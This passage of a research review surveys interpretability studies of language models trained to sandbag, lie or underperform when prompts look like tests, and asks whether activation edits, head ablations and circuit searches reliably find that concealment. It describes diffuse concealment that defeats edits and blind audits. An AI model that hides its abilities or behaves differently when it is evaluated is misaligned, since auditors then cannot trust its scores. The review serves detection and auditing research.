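| Llama-3-8B, password | 13 | 17 | 12–30 | 1.00 |
| Mistral-7B, password | 30 | 19 | 30 | 1.00 |
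| Qwen2.5-7B, password | 9 | 19 | None | −0.02 |

The first two organisms fit the rule almost perfectly, but the other three did not. Under the rule, the edit should fail after the commit. In the third organism, it still worked 13 layers after the estimated commit, and in the fourth, it worked only after the commit. The fifth should have had a window from layer 9 to layer 19 in which the edit worked, but it had no such window.

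An auditor can't use the estimates to predict which organisms the edit will fail in. The estimates predicted a window in 28 of the 33 organisms, including all five where the edit failed. The edit succeeded in all five organisms without a predicted window. Moving the estimated commit one layer earlier would correctly predict two of the failures but misclassify two more successes. The rule may still be right, since the strongest write may not be the last one and the largest drop in $\rho_\ell$ may not mark the first commit. For now, the method predicts where to try the edit much better than whether it will work.

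### The five failures

Editing more layers helped in all five failures, but by very different amounts. "All layers" here means every layer in the upper two-thirds of the network.

| Organism | Recovery, one layer | Recovery, all layers |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, evaluation cue | 0.44 | 0.95 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, password | −0.02 | 0.72 |
| Mistral-7B, evaluation cue | 0.14 | 0.64 |
| Mistral-7B, password (first) | 0.02 | 0.47 |
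| Mistral-7B, password (second) | 0.00 | 0.16 |

The first failure was only partial, since the edit raised the score from 20 to 53 correct answers out of 100. Tan and colleagues attribute the failure to layers that kept writing the intent up to layer 26, after the model had begun to commit to the answer at about layer 24. In the last organism, the strength of the writes and the clustering of answers both changed gradually over about fifteen layers. Tan and colleagues conclude that each layer wrote a little of the intent and committed a little of the answer. Both explanations are plausible, but they offered them after seeing the results.

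Editing every layer isn't a safe default either. In 11 of the 33 organisms it recovered less than editing the best single layer did, and in two Qwen organisms recovery fell from about 1.0 to 0.44 and 0.57. The repeated edits may disturb something else the model needs.

### Concealment with no gap to edit

Every single-layer edit failed on the remaining 15 organisms. When the password is missing, many of their middle layers each change the whole internal state instead of writing along one axis. Editing the chosen layer recovered a median of 2% of the lost accuracy and at most 18%. Editing all the layers together recovered at most 9%.

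The causal model explains why. If the same layer writes the intent and part of the answer, an edit before that layer is too early to remove the intent, and an edit after it is too late to change that part of the answer. The researchers built these organisms to work this way, but diffuse concealment can also arise without anyone designing it, since the Mistral organism with a recovery of 0.16 developed a similar pattern from ordinary fine-tuning.

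An auditor cannot treat a failed edit as evidence that a model is honest, because a concealing model can show no improvement at any layer, just as a model with nothing to hide would. A failed edit also does not prove that the concealment has no compact circuit, since the edit tests only one direction per layer. A small group of heads could still be responsible if the group's output varied along many directions.

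Tan and colleagues recovered these organisms' ability in another way, by storing what attention heads normally read from the password's tokens and making it available at every layer of a locked run. This restored all of the lost accuracy in both kinds of password organism. They prove that, with exact arithmetic, the method gives the same answers as putting the password in the prompt. The result confirms that the ability was intact, but it doesn't help locate the concealment. It also showed that the locks were crude, because a wrong password in the same format worked as well as the right one.

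### Several layers writing to one place

An edit that works at one layer does not mean that the responsible components are in that layer. *Routing Subspaces* (2026) demonstrates the difference with models fine-tuned to answer worse when a question looks like a test than when it looks like an ordinary request. The study replaced the attention output of chosen layers with the output of the same layers before fine-tuning, and measured how much of the original accuracy returned. These are the results for Gemma-2-2B:

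| Layers replaced | Accuracy recovered |
|---|---|
| 14 | 24% |
| 15 | −6% |
| 16 | 12% |
| 17 | 35% |
| 14–17 together | 94% |

This is compatible with the finding that one layer is usually enough, because the two interventions do different things. Suppose four layers each write a quarter of the intent. Replacing one layer's output removes only that quarter, while overwriting the running sum after the fourth layer removes all of the intent. Both results therefore fit a process in which several layers write along one axis and a later layer reads the sum. To remove the components themselves, an engineer would have to find all the ones that write the intent.

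*Routing Subspaces* also predicts where an intervention will work. Before intervening, the researchers chose a window of four layers slightly past the middle of each network. In those layers, they changed the stream along the direction that separates test-like from ordinary prompts. They tried this on four models and three trained behaviors: sandbagging, refusal and sycophancy (agreeing with the user's stated opinion). The difference between the two kinds of prompt shrank by more than 0.12 in ten of the twelve cases. In Gemma-2-2B, where the difference was in test accuracy, its average over five training runs fell from 0.240 to 0.024.

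As in Frank's experiments, the main version of this edit reverses the direction instead of just removing it. The random-direction controls used only removal, so they are not an exact match. But in Gemma-2-2B, removal alone reduced the gap on the test-like prompts from 0.283 to 0.007, while removing a random direction left it at 0.287. General damage is therefore unlikely to explain the drop in this model.

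Both clear failures involved sycophancy. In Llama-3-8B the gap stayed at 0.625, and in Gemma-2-9B it shrank by only 0.013. The paper suggests that the behavior either needed more than one direction or lay outside the chosen layers. Editing at a fixed depth would also have failed in three of Tan and colleagues' Mistral organisms, where the edit worked only between layers 27 and 30 of 32. Measuring where each model writes the intent seems a better guide than assuming it is always in the middle layers.

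### Changes in how heads work together

Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues (2026), in *Eliciting Sandbagged LLM Capability via Structural Interventions on Attention-Head Functional Networks*, studied larger models, with 20 to 70 billion parameters, and started from a statistical pattern instead of a causal theory. They ran each model on the same 400 questions with an honest prompt and a sandbagging prompt. For every pair of heads, they measured how closely the heads' outputs varied together from question to question. They linked the most similar 25% of pairs and used a separate set of honest runs to divide the heads into communities, groups whose members tend to vary together. The main measure for head $i$, in a model with $M$ heads, is

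$$k_i = \frac{\text{links from head } i \text{ to heads in its own community}}{M - 1}$$

The average of this measure fell under sandbagging in all 16 combinations of four models and four ways of finding communities. In Mistral-24B, for example, it fell from 7.0% to 5.9% with one of the methods. The 16 results are not independent, because the four methods analyze the same activity in each model. Rewording the honest prompt changed the measure by at most 0.24 percentage points, less than the smallest fall under sandbagging (0.31 points).

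Both conditions keep the same number of links by design, so a fall within communities means that more of the strongest links ran between them, not that heads became less coordinated overall. The researchers also tried prompts that asked for random answers or a refusal, and found much smaller changes in the two models they report. They did not report results for a prompt that openly asks for an incorrect option as a harmless exercise, which would be the counterpart of asking for a city that is not the capital.

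They then removed the heads that had lost the most links within their communities. In the sandbagging condition, accuracy on a broad knowledge test rose from 24% to 53% in Mistral-24B and from 27% to 65% in Qwen3-32B. Removing the same number of randomly chosen heads left accuracy at 22% and 27%. Accuracy in the honest condition fell by no more than 1.25 percentage points in the main comparisons.

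Niyigaba and colleagues say that their methods do not establish a concrete causal link between the network patterns and sandbagging. The removal experiment shows that the chosen heads contribute to the poor scores, but the loss of links may be a by-product that marks useful heads without causing the poor scores. Two other measures of similarity produced different sets of heads, and removing each set also restored some of the ability, so the method doesn't single out one circuit.

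The selected heads might be among the components that write along the sandbagging axis. As the researchers removed more of these heads, the residual stream moved further towards its honest average, while removing matched random heads had little effect. Testing this hypothesis would require measuring what each head writes along the axis and then changing only that part of its output.

The method was less useful for organisms with trained-in sandbagging. Niyigaba and colleagues started the model's reply with a phrase that committed it to giving the correct answer, which recovered some of the ability in four organisms. Also removing the selected heads raised accuracy by at most about a further half a percentage point. Results were more encouraging in a separate comparison on one organism with diffuse concealment, where removing heads chosen by their lost links gave 37% accuracy, compared with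 4% for heads chosen by how much their activity changed.

### What the tests leave out

#### Installed behavior

All these studies use models that someone instructed or trained to underperform, and how a model is trained can determine how easy the behavior is to find. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) trained 61 models to show harmless habits, such as mentioning submarines whenever a conversation turned to military matters. They used seven training methods and adjusted them so that models with the same habit showed it about equally often. Tools that read internal activity still detected the habit much more easily in some models than in others. The habit was often harder to detect when the researchers worked it into a model's original training data instead of adding it afterwards. The models were small, at about a billion parameters, and none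 deliberately underperformed.

Tan and colleagues' results vary even when the training method is the same. The five Mistral password organisms differ only in their random seed, yet the edit failed on two of them and worked on the other three only in very late layers. It would be risky to assume that sandbagging nobody deliberately trained into a model would follow the pattern of the successful cases.

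#### Knowing the answer in advance

Tan and colleagues also knew which prompts unlocked each organism. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) tested detection without that knowledge. One team prepared five models, two of which sandbagged, and a second team had to identify which ones. In the first round, the second team could use probes for deception but could not train the models, and it classified only one of the five correctly.

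The probes gave high scores to one of the sandbagging models on many tests, but the team did not trust them enough to act on the scores. The probes could not distinguish the other sandbagging model's locked and unlocked states. They also reacted to harmless habits that the first team had planted, such as frequent double negatives. An axis computed from prompts that differ in such a habit could mislead in the same way. Taylor and colleagues warn that a method that works once the answers are known might not have worked in the blind test.

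#### One letter at one position

In a multiple-choice test, the model commits to a single letter at a known position, so the moment of commitment is unusually easy to find. Longer answers may have no such moment. *The Point of No Return* (2026) finds that a model's written reasoning becomes committed to deception at a sentence boundary rather than at a single token, and therefore patches the selected heads over the whole sentence. A window rule for free text would have to specify a range of words as well as a range of layers.

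A single axis may also be too simple to capture more varied behavior. *Telling FIBS* (2026) cites evidence that models may represent deception along many directions at once. An average difference over 40 similar questions would reflect only what those questions have in common.

#### An honest run to copy

The edit needs the honest average, and getting that for a password organism requires the password. Anyone who has the password can type it in instead of using the edit. Tan and colleagues leave open whether correct answers alone, without an honest run, would be enough to build the edit.

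Niyigaba and colleagues tried to do without the password by using runs with the started reply as their honest condition, since these runs recovered part of the ability. This comparison can only show what differs between a locked run and a partly unlocked one, which may be why the selected heads added so little in most of those organisms. *Routing Subspaces* needs ordinary-looking prompts that the model still answers well, and its search for the responsible layers also needs a copy of the model from before fine-tuning. An outside auditor may not have such prompts or the earlier copy.

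## Checking whether the same circuit is found again

Suppose a second team repeats the search that produced the 12 lying heads, using new questions, and gets a different list. The lists might differ because of noise, since a head's importance varies from question to question and each team averaged over a limited number of questions. Or several lists might explain the lie equally well, in which case no number of questions could show which is right. Statisticians call this second problem non-identifiability. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) separates the two problems because they need different remedies. More data reduces noise, but choosing between equally good explanations takes a different kind of test.

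The title refers to a 2009 experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. A standard analysis found brain activity related to human emotions, because the researchers had not corrected for the number of comparisons.

### Two heads that can each produce the lie

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* works through a network small enough to check by hand. In terms of the Australian example, let $X$ be 1 when the prompt contains the instruction to lie and 0 when it doesn't. Two heads, $A$ and $B$, each copy the instruction, and the model lies ($Y = 1$) if either head is on:

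$$A = X, \qquad B = X, \qquad Y = A \lor B$$

There are four candidate circuits: neither head, $A$ alone, $B$ alone, and both. To test a candidate, a researcher sets every head outside it to 0 and counts how often the output differs from the full model's. If a share $p$ of the prompts contains the instruction, the error rates are

$$L(\{A\}) = L(\{B\}) = L(\{A,B\}) = 0, \qquad L(\varnothing) = p$$

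With $B$ off, $A$ still copies the instruction, so the model still lies exactly when told to. Three of the four circuits are therefore perfectly faithful, and testing more prompts won't distinguish them because their errors are already zero.

Researchers often prefer the smallest faithful circuit. Here that rule excludes the pair, which is the only complete description of the network, and leaves a tie between $A$ and $B$. No other rule that treats the two heads alike can break the tie, because swapping their names leaves the network unchanged.

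Changing one attention head at a time distinguishes between the candidate circuits. Each circuit predicts how the model will behave after the change, and it predicts no effect if the changed head is outside the circuit.

| Prompt and change | Full model | $A$ alone predicts | $B$ alone predicts | Both predict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest prompt, turn $A$ on | Lie | Lie | Truth | Lie |
| Honest prompt, turn $B$ on | Lie | Truth | Lie | Lie |
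| Lying prompt, turn $A$ off | Lie | Truth | Lie | Lie |
| Lying prompt, turn $B$ off | Lie | Lie | Truth | Lie |

Only the circuit with both heads is right every time.

The table also shows why adding and removing signal can find different heads, because turning $A$ on produces a lie but turning it off changes nothing. The same kind of redundancy may explain why Pandey found an effect in the 70-billion-parameter Llama models only when copying activity into them.

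In a network with two heads, it is obvious which interventions would separate the redundant paths, but in a large model those paths may depend on the prompt. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* treats how to choose interventions in that case as an open problem.

### Backup heads

Heads $A$ and $B$ are always on together, whereas the backup heads in GPT-2 small stay largely inactive until something disables the heads that normally copy the name. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (Chen, Jin and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar finding from 2023. When McGrath and colleagues ablated an important head or layer, another component took over its function. They called this the hydra effect, and researchers also call it self-repair.

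A small change turns the two-head network into an example of it. Let $B$ switch on only when the instruction is present and $A$ is off:

$$A = X, \qquad B = X \land \lnot A, \qquad Y = A \lor B$$

Now $A$ produces every lie and $B$ does nothing in ordinary use. If a researcher removes $A$, however, $B$ produces the same answer, so $A$ looks unimportant. The faithfulness test is also misleading. Testing $B$ alone means setting $A$ to 0, which turns $B$ on. $B$ then reproduces every lie and gets a perfect score, even though the intact model never uses it.

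Removing heads in pairs would expose the backup, but Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct has 523,776 pairs of heads, and a head may have more than one backup. Chen and colleagues tested three edges in GPT-2 on the task of completing the sentence about Mary and John. The model still chose the right name at least 99.8% of the time when they removed any one of the edges, so a search that tests edges one at a time would have discarded all three. Removing any two lowered accuracy to about 31%.

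### How much the circuit changes with the questions

Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, measured how much each edge's effect varies across prompts in GPT-2 small. When they patched every edge separately on every prompt, the standard deviation of an edge's effect was often close to half its average. When they used edge attribution patching, a faster approximation, the standard deviation often exceeded the average.

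They then compared whole circuits by the Jaccard index, the number of edges two circuits share divided by the number that appear in either:

$$J(E_1, E_2) = \frac{|E_1 \cap E_2|}{|E_1 \cup E_2|}$$

Two lists of 12 heads with eight in common have an index of 8/16, or 0.5. The experiment covered three harmless tasks in GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama-3.2-1B. The error in the last column is the share of prompts on which the circuit and the full model gave different answers.

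| What changed between searches | Average overlap | Average error |
|---|---|---|
| Same prompts, resampled with repeats | 0.561 | 44% |
| New prompts of the same type | 0.790 | 30% |
| Paraphrased prompts | 0.799 | 15% |

Resampling old prompts changed the circuit more than writing new ones did. This may be because a resampled set behaves like a smaller dataset, since it omits about 37% of the original prompts and repeats others. The rows also cover slightly different tasks, because Méloux and colleagues paraphrased the prompts for only two of the three.

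The overlaps are limited evidence because many of these circuits had high error rates. Disagreement among circuits that reproduce the model poorly doesn't mean that several good ones exist. Méloux and colleagues similarly note that non-identifiability would be expected to cause instability, but that noise and approximation error can cause it too.

One of their comparisons comes closer to the second problem. They kept the prompts fixed and changed the search settings in Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, on a task where the model must name a year later than the one in the prompt. Six of the seven settings gave circuits with an error of 19% or 20%. One of the six was the median circuit, and its overlap with the other five ranged from 0.086 to 0.571. Differences in size explain some of the low overlap, since the circuits had between 10 and 28 edges, but the smallest circuit shared only three of its ten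 edges with the largest.

### Faithful circuits with little in common

Chen and colleagues went looking for alternatives on purpose. Their search gives every edge in GPT-2 an adjustable score and optimizes four things at once. The circuit has to perform the task with every other edge set to zero, it has to be small, and the rest of the model has to fail without it. The fourth requirement is new, and it penalizes edges that an earlier search has already used:

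$$\text{overlap penalty} = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{e \in R} q_e$$

Here $R$ contains the edges already used, $N$ is the number of edges in the model, and $q_e$, a number between 0 and 1, is how strongly the new search favors edge $e$.

On the sentences about Mary and John, the method found one circuit of 1,158 edges and another of 1,289. Both produced the right name on every prompt, but they shared only 96 edges, or 4.1% of the edges found in either. Two random sets of these sizes would share about 46. The researchers then ran 20 searches on each of nine tasks. On each task, the edges common to all 20 searches made up between 0.15% and 1.03% of all the edges found.

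That figure is less damaging than it sounds, because an edge drops out of the common set if a single search misses it. An edge that appeared only by chance would almost never turn up in all 20 searches. On the name task, 11 edges appeared in all 20 of the searches with the overlap penalty. The full circuits differed, but when Chen and colleagues reduced them to a shared core of 11 edges, that core still produced the right name more than 90% of the time.

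Even this core may not be essential. It includes the three edges described earlier, and when the researchers prohibited them, the search found no circuit that scored above 80% on the whole task. They then split the prompts by the order of the names, into those that began like "When Mary and John" and those that began like "When John and Mary", with John as the giver in both. For each set, the search found small, effective circuits that avoided all three edges.

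So more circuits can fit a narrower set of prompts. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* proves a related result, that dropping tests can only enlarge the set of explanations that fit perfectly. Chen and colleagues found the same pattern in another experiment, which used a different search method. The lowest overlap between repeated searches was 6% when circuits only had to favor the right name, and 34% when they had to match the model's probabilities for every word. Searches for concealment circuits often use one kind of question and a one-word answer, the conditions that allow the most alternative circuits.

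#### Whether the model uses all of them

Chen and colleagues argue that their circuits are active side by side in normal use, unlike backups. The evidence for this is weaker than the evidence that the circuits exist. Each circuit works when the rest of the model is switched off, but so would a backup. When the researchers removed either of the two large circuits, accuracy fell to about 46%, which a simple backup arrangement would have prevented. However, the shared core could explain this drop, since removing just two of its edges does even more damage.

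Some differences between circuits also come from arbitrary choices in the search. The automated method ACDC removes edges one by one and keeps those whose removal noticeably changes the output. In the network where both heads are always on, ACDC would remove whichever head it tried first, because the second head makes up for the loss, and would then have to keep the second. When Chen and colleagues changed only the order in which ACDC visited the heads within each layer of GPT-2, the resulting circuits shared 174 of the 608 edges found in total.

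### Different circuits, one mechanism

Two circuits that differ only because a search broke a tie may still describe the same computation. Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) tested this possibility in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*. Jingcheng Niu also co-wrote *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, so the two papers are better read as parts of one discussion than as opposing positions.

The task is to copy a word. The model is given five words followed by a sixth, then some unrelated words, then the first five again, and has to produce the sixth. Bayat Makou and colleagues varied only how common the words were, using four frequency bands and a mixed control. They ran ACDC three times for each of these five conditions in each of five Pythia models (70 million to 1.4 billion parameters), which produced 75 circuits.

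In the largest model, circuits for rare and common words differed from each other little more than circuits from repeated searches on the same kind of word. Circuits from different conditions had an average overlap of 0.366, while two circuits from the same condition overlapped by only 0.385.

To find out whether the differences had a function, the researchers started with the edges that every condition shared. They then added the edges that only one condition had selected, and measured how much this improved the circuit on that condition and on the others:

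$$\text{transfer efficiency} = \frac{\text{average improvement on the other conditions}}{\text{improvement on the edges' own condition}}$$

A value of 1 means the edges help with all words equally, and a value near 0 means they help only with their own kind of word. The results ranged from 0.81 in the smallest model to 0.97 in the largest, so edges that looked specific to rare words were almost as useful for common ones. In the four larger models, the edges shared by most conditions recovered at least 99% of the full circuits' performance.

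Finding no difference is informative only if the test could have detected one, so Bayat Makou and colleagues trained small transformers to follow one of two rules depending on a cue, either copying from the prompt or ignoring it and answering from memory. Direct ablations confirmed that the two rules relied on different components in six of these models, and the procedure from the main experiment detected the difference in all six. The main experiment could still have missed specialization at particular word positions or inside a single head, because its circuits consist of edges between whole components.

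They also found that a common way of scoring circuits can hide such results. Many studies keep all the outgoing connections of every selected component, including connections the search rejected. Keeping them all raised the apparent accuracy of some circuits by as much as 85 percentage points compared with keeping only the selected connections.

Removing any one of 69 of the 75 circuits reduced copying to zero, and removing any one of the other six left it at 0.44% or less. By contrast, removing one of the two independent heads in the earlier example leaves the lie intact. An engineer who wanted to stop the copying could have used any of the 75 lists. If circuits for lying were related in the same way as these 75 are, disagreement between two lists would matter less for removing the behavior, though it would still matter for explaining it.

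A researcher could run the same transfer test on lying. They would find one circuit with the prompt "Tell a lie" and another with "Answer falsely", then check whether the edges found in only one circuit also help the model lie when it is given the other prompt.

### Whether two analysts would give the same account

Mahale (2026) disputes this reassuring interpretation in *Explanation Multiplicity*, which examines whether two competent people who analyze the same model with the same software would describe it the same way. This matters in practice because the EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to document how those systems work.

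Mahale used GPT-2 small and the sentences about Mary and John. He varied seven choices that an analyst has to make, such as the search method, the form of ablation and the measure of faithfulness, and took every option from published software. This gave 15,840 combinations, of which 7,561 produced a circuit. A fixed program then turned each circuit into a short statement saying whether the behavior lay mainly in early, middle or late layers and how many components it involved. If $n_c$ of $N$ combinations lead to statement $c$, the chance that two of them disagree is

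$$F = 1 - \frac{\sum_c n_c (n_c - 1)}{N(N-1)}$$

If seven of ten analysts named the early layers and three named the late layers, $F$ would be 1 − (42 + 6)/90, or 0.47. In the study, $F$ was 0.73. The most common statement, that the behavior was in early layers, came from 41% of the combinations, and the next most common, that it was in late layers, came from 28%.

The statements mention circuit size, so they can differ simply because the circuits are different sizes. When Mahale compared only circuits with the same number of edges, $F$, which measures how often the statements differ, fell to 0.2746, compared with 0.4230 for random circuits of the same sizes. The edges themselves differed far more, with a median overlap of 4%.

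The comparison suggests that the searches find something real, but it depends heavily on the size of the circuit.

| Edges in the circuit | Disagreement, discovered circuits | Disagreement, random circuits |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.45 | 0.73 |
| 100 | 0.58 | 0.66 |
| 500 | 0.43 | 0.14 |
| 2,000 | 0.57 | 0.00 |
| 10,000 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

A large random circuit touches every component, so it always gets the same description. The discovered circuits are therefore less consistent than random ones at 500 to 2,000 edges. Circuits of ten edges make up 53% of the pairs used to compute the two averages, and circuits of 10,000 edges, whose descriptions always match, make up another 36%. The averages are therefore a poor guide to circuits of intermediate size.

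Mahale reports that knowing which sentences one circuit got right barely helps predict which ones another will get right. This is evidence against a single shared mechanism. Two circuits were right about equally often and agreed on about 60% of examples, but their Cohen's kappa was only 0.015, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

This is a fair objection to treating all discovered circuits as interchangeable, but it doesn't refute Bayat Makou and colleagues. Their claim concerns circuits that reproduce the model well, and in every model but the smallest, each of their circuits kept at least 80% of the model's accuracy. In Mahale's grid, a third of the circuits have ten edges, and accuracy at the low end is about 51%. Circuits that hardly work can be expected to make unrelated mistakes. That explanation is less convincing at sizes where accuracy reaches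 95%, because kappa stays below 0.05 at every size. The two studies also differ in task, model and search method. Mahale planned to repeat the analysis on Pythia-160M but had not done so as of August 2026.

### Certified circuits

In *Certified Circuits*, Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026) try to guarantee stability instead of measuring it afterwards. Their method, which works with any circuit search, deletes each example from the dataset with probability $p_{\text{del}}$, runs the search on what remains, and repeats this many times. A component is included in the circuit if more than a share $\tau$ of the searches select it and excluded if more than that share reject it. Otherwise, the method leaves it undecided.

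They prove that each decision will then stay the same, with a chosen level of confidence, after any $r$ changes to the dataset, where a change adds, deletes or replaces one example:

$$r = \left\lfloor \frac{\log(1.5 - \tau)}{\log p_{\text{del}}} \right\rfloor$$

With $\tau = 0.95$ and $p_{\text{del}} = 0.9$, the formula gives 5, but each search then uses only a tenth of the data on average. With $p_{\text{del}} = 0.5$, the formula gives zero however well the searches agree.

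Leaving out the undecided components also made the circuits smaller. In GPT-2 small, certified circuits used up to 80% fewer edges than ordinary ones and were at least as accurate. GPT-2 small is the only language model in the study, and the other models recognize images. It has about 124 million parameters, while the chat model with the 12 heads linked to lying is more than 60 times as large.

The certificate accounts for noise in the choice of examples but not for non-identifiability. In the two-head network, a version of ACDC that always tried removing $A$ first would remove it and keep $B$ every time. The method would then certify $B$, although $A$ fits equally well. The certificate also does not cover a change of search method or ablation, which caused some of the largest differences in the other studies.

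Anani and colleagues mention a second kind of guarantee, from Hadad and colleagues (2026), who fix the circuit in advance and formally prove that it remains faithful when the input changes slightly. Such a proof would help to confirm a circuit for lying across small variations in the prompt, but it would not show that a second search would find the same circuit.

### What a claim about concealment should report

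The simplest check is to resample the questions and repeat the search. Méloux and colleagues suggest repeating it at least 100 times, and tentatively propose that the circuits found should have an average overlap above 0.8. Two lists of 12 heads would need to share 11 to meet that standard. None of the studies of lying, refusal or sandbagging appears to report this overlap.

A claim also needs a comparison with a case in which there is nothing to find. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends running the entire search on $B$ altered versions of the problem and calculating

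$$\hat{p} = \frac{1 + \text{number of altered versions that score at least as well}}{B + 1}$$

Twenty randomized versions are enough for a p-value below 0.05. Randomizing the model's weights would be too easy a comparison for lying, because a random network has no information about the capital of Australia to conceal. Shuffling the labels "lying" and "honest" among the prompts would be a stricter comparison. If the search still found 12 heads that seemed to control the difference between the two groups, the original 12 would be weak evidence of a circuit for lying.

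Some studies of concealment do report related checks.

| Check | Studies that report something close to it |
|---|---|
| Test the result on other prompts | Frank for censorship |
| Use more than one method | Frank for censorship, Niyigaba and colleagues for sandbagging |
| Compare with random components | Yang and colleagues for lying, Niyigaba and colleagues for sandbagging, and Frank for the gate's effect on later heads |
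| Both add and remove activity | Frank for censorship, Pandey for false statements |

The 12 lying heads have the least support of this kind. Besides the missing controls described earlier, Huan and colleagues report no second search.

Using three measures of similarity, Niyigaba and colleagues found different sets of heads, and removing any one set restored some of the hidden ability. This is the closest result to a direct observation of several circuits for one form of concealment. The sets may contribute separately to the poor scores, or they may be different parts of one path. Removing two of them together would help to decide, because accuracy should rise well above what either removal achieves alone if the sets contribute separately, whereas the second removal should add little if they lie on the same path.

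## Checking whether a circuit belongs to one behaviour

Every search might find the same 12 lying heads because the model needs those heads for any short answer, true or false. To rule this out, a researcher has to show that the circuit is specific, meaning that removing it affects lying more than it affects other behaviors. One way is to remove the circuit, measure both lying and an unrelated skill such as arithmetic, and compare the results with those from removing 12 randomly chosen heads.

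Some behaviors break more easily than others, however, so a large effect on arithmetic might only mean that arithmetic is fragile. Li and Subramani therefore keep the task fixed and change which circuit they remove. For task $A$ out of $n$ tasks, they compute

$$\text{specificity gap} = \Delta_A^A - \frac{1}{n-1} \sum_{B \neq A} \Delta_A^B$$

where $\Delta_A^B$ is the number of percentage points by which accuracy on $A$ falls when they remove the circuit for $B$. The same calculation would work for lying, with the rate of lying in place of accuracy. Suppose that removing the lying circuit lowers this rate by 80 points and removing a random set lowers it by 5 (invented numbers). The circuit looks important. But if removing the circuits for refusal, storytelling and arithmetic lowers the rate of lying by 80, 75 and 70 points, the gap is only 80 − 75 = 5 points.

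### Six tasks in five models

Li and Subramani measured the gap in five models with 2 to 4 billion parameters, using six harmless tasks: addition, Boolean logic, the sentences about Mary and John, finding an object's color in a passage, and easy and hard science questions. For each of 1,000 examples per task, they selected the 10% of components with the highest attribution scores. A task's circuit consists of the components selected for at least half of its examples. Reuse is the average share of an example's selected components that belong to the task's circuit.

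They ran every experiment with two attribution methods, EAP-IG and relevance patching (RelP). RelP replaces the gradient with a signal that conserves the total attribution from layer to layer. They also repeated the searches with individual MLP neurons as the components.

| | Heads and MLP blocks, EAP-IG | Heads and MLP blocks, RelP | Neurons, EAP-IG | Neurons, RelP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median reuse | 88.6% | 78.4% | 3.9% | 4.5% |
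| Average necessity | 0.56 | 0.11 | 0.49 | 0.50 |
| Average specificity gap (points) | 0.7 | 5.4 | 29.4 | 26.8 |

Circuits of heads and MLP blocks recur across examples but are barely specific to one behaviour. Removing the EAP-IG circuits does a lot of damage, but about equally on every task. The RelP circuits have a small gap partly because removing them does little more damage than removing a random set. Their average gap of 5.4 points comes almost entirely from the two Gemma models, which have gaps of about 13 points, while the other three models range from −1.0 to 1.1. Replacing components with an average instead of zero gave similar gaps (1.6 and 6.9 points), so the choice of ablation doesn't explain the result.

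#### Why the circuits overlap

Most of the overlap comes from MLP blocks. In Llama-3.2-3B, 17 components belong to the EAP-IG circuits of all six tasks, and 14 of them are MLP blocks. Li and Subramani suggest that these blocks do general work that any task requires, such as retrieving stored knowledge. The other three components are attention heads. One attends mainly to the marker at the start of the text, and the other two attend to whichever words matter for the task.

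This overlap is hard to avoid because the circuits are so large. With EAP-IG, the addition circuit in Llama-3.2-3B includes all 28 MLP blocks. In Gemma 2 2B, the selection for each addition example includes 23.7 of 26 on average. Removing nearly every MLP block would probably disable any task, so these circuits were unlikely to show a large gap. Circuits this large also leave few or no MLP blocks for the random control, which should contain the same mix of component types.

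Li and Subramani looked for parts of the circuits that were specific to one task. They took the components that appeared in every example of a task, compared two tasks at a time, and removed only the components that one task didn't share with the other. Removing addition's components this way eliminated 95% of accuracy on addition and 25% on the other tasks. For each of the other five tasks, removing the supposedly exclusive components hurt accuracy on other tasks about as much as on the task itself, or more.

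The attribution method can influence a circuit more than the task does. EAP-IG circuits for two different tasks overlapped by 0.56 on average, whereas EAP-IG and RelP circuits for the same task overlapped by 0.23. In a simplified example, two circuits that share 20 MLP blocks and each have eight heads the other lacks overlap by 20/36, or 0.56. A second method that favors other components would produce a different list for either task. If two teams' lists of lying components overlapped by 0.56, that would therefore be weak evidence of a lying circuit unless both lists overlapped less with a list for an unrelated task such as arithmetic.

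#### Smaller components

Neuron circuits are more specific because two tasks can use the same MLP block but different neurons inside it. They recur less because the neurons also differ between examples of the same task. On the Mary and John task, removing the neurons that recurred didn't change accuracy.

Another experiment, on Gemma 2 2B, suggests why. It used features, which are patterns of activity that a separately trained network (a sparse autoencoder) extracts from the model. Removing the 256 features that recurred across the name examples left accuracy at 100%, but removing each example's own top features made the correct name more than 100,000 times less likely. Li and Subramani conclude that the recurring features represent the sentence template, while the features that select the name differ from example to example.

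A search for a lying circuit could run into the same problem. The neurons that recur across questions might only represent the instruction "Tell a lie". The neurons that keep "Canberra" out of one answer could be different from those that keep "Paris" out of another.

Specificity also depends on the task. In *Sparse Feature Coactivation Reveals Causal Semantic Modules in Large Language Models* (2025), removing features for facts about countries left accuracy on other tasks at or near 100% in most cases. Removing features for changing verb forms lowered accuracy on every task, in some cases to 62–73%. We therefore can't use Li and Subramani's averages to predict how specific a lying circuit would be, especially one like the 12 lying heads, which contains no MLP blocks.

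### Heads that suppress likely words

A component can specialize in suppressing words without taking part in concealment. The best-studied examples are two attention heads in GPT-2 small, head 7 in layer 10 and head 10 in layer 11. In 2022, Wang and colleagues found that both lower the score of "Mary" when "Mary" is the right answer. They attend to names just as the heads that copy names do, but have the opposite effect on the output. On this task alone, they seem to make the model perform worse.

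In *Copy Suppression* (2023), McDougall, Conmy and colleagues examined what the layer-10 head does in ordinary web text. In the phrase "All's fair in love and", earlier layers predict "love" again because the word has just appeared. The head detects this prediction, attends back to "love" and lowers its score, which makes "war" more likely. McDougall and colleagues call this copy suppression. In a sample of the cases where the head had the largest effect, 80% fitted this description.

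To measure how much of the head's work this explains, they removed everything the head does except copy suppression. They compared the resulting change in the model's predictions, $D_{\text{rest}}$, with the change from removing the head's whole direct effect, $D_{\text{all}}$:

$$\text{effect explained} = 1 - \frac{D_{\text{rest}}}{D_{\text{all}}}$$

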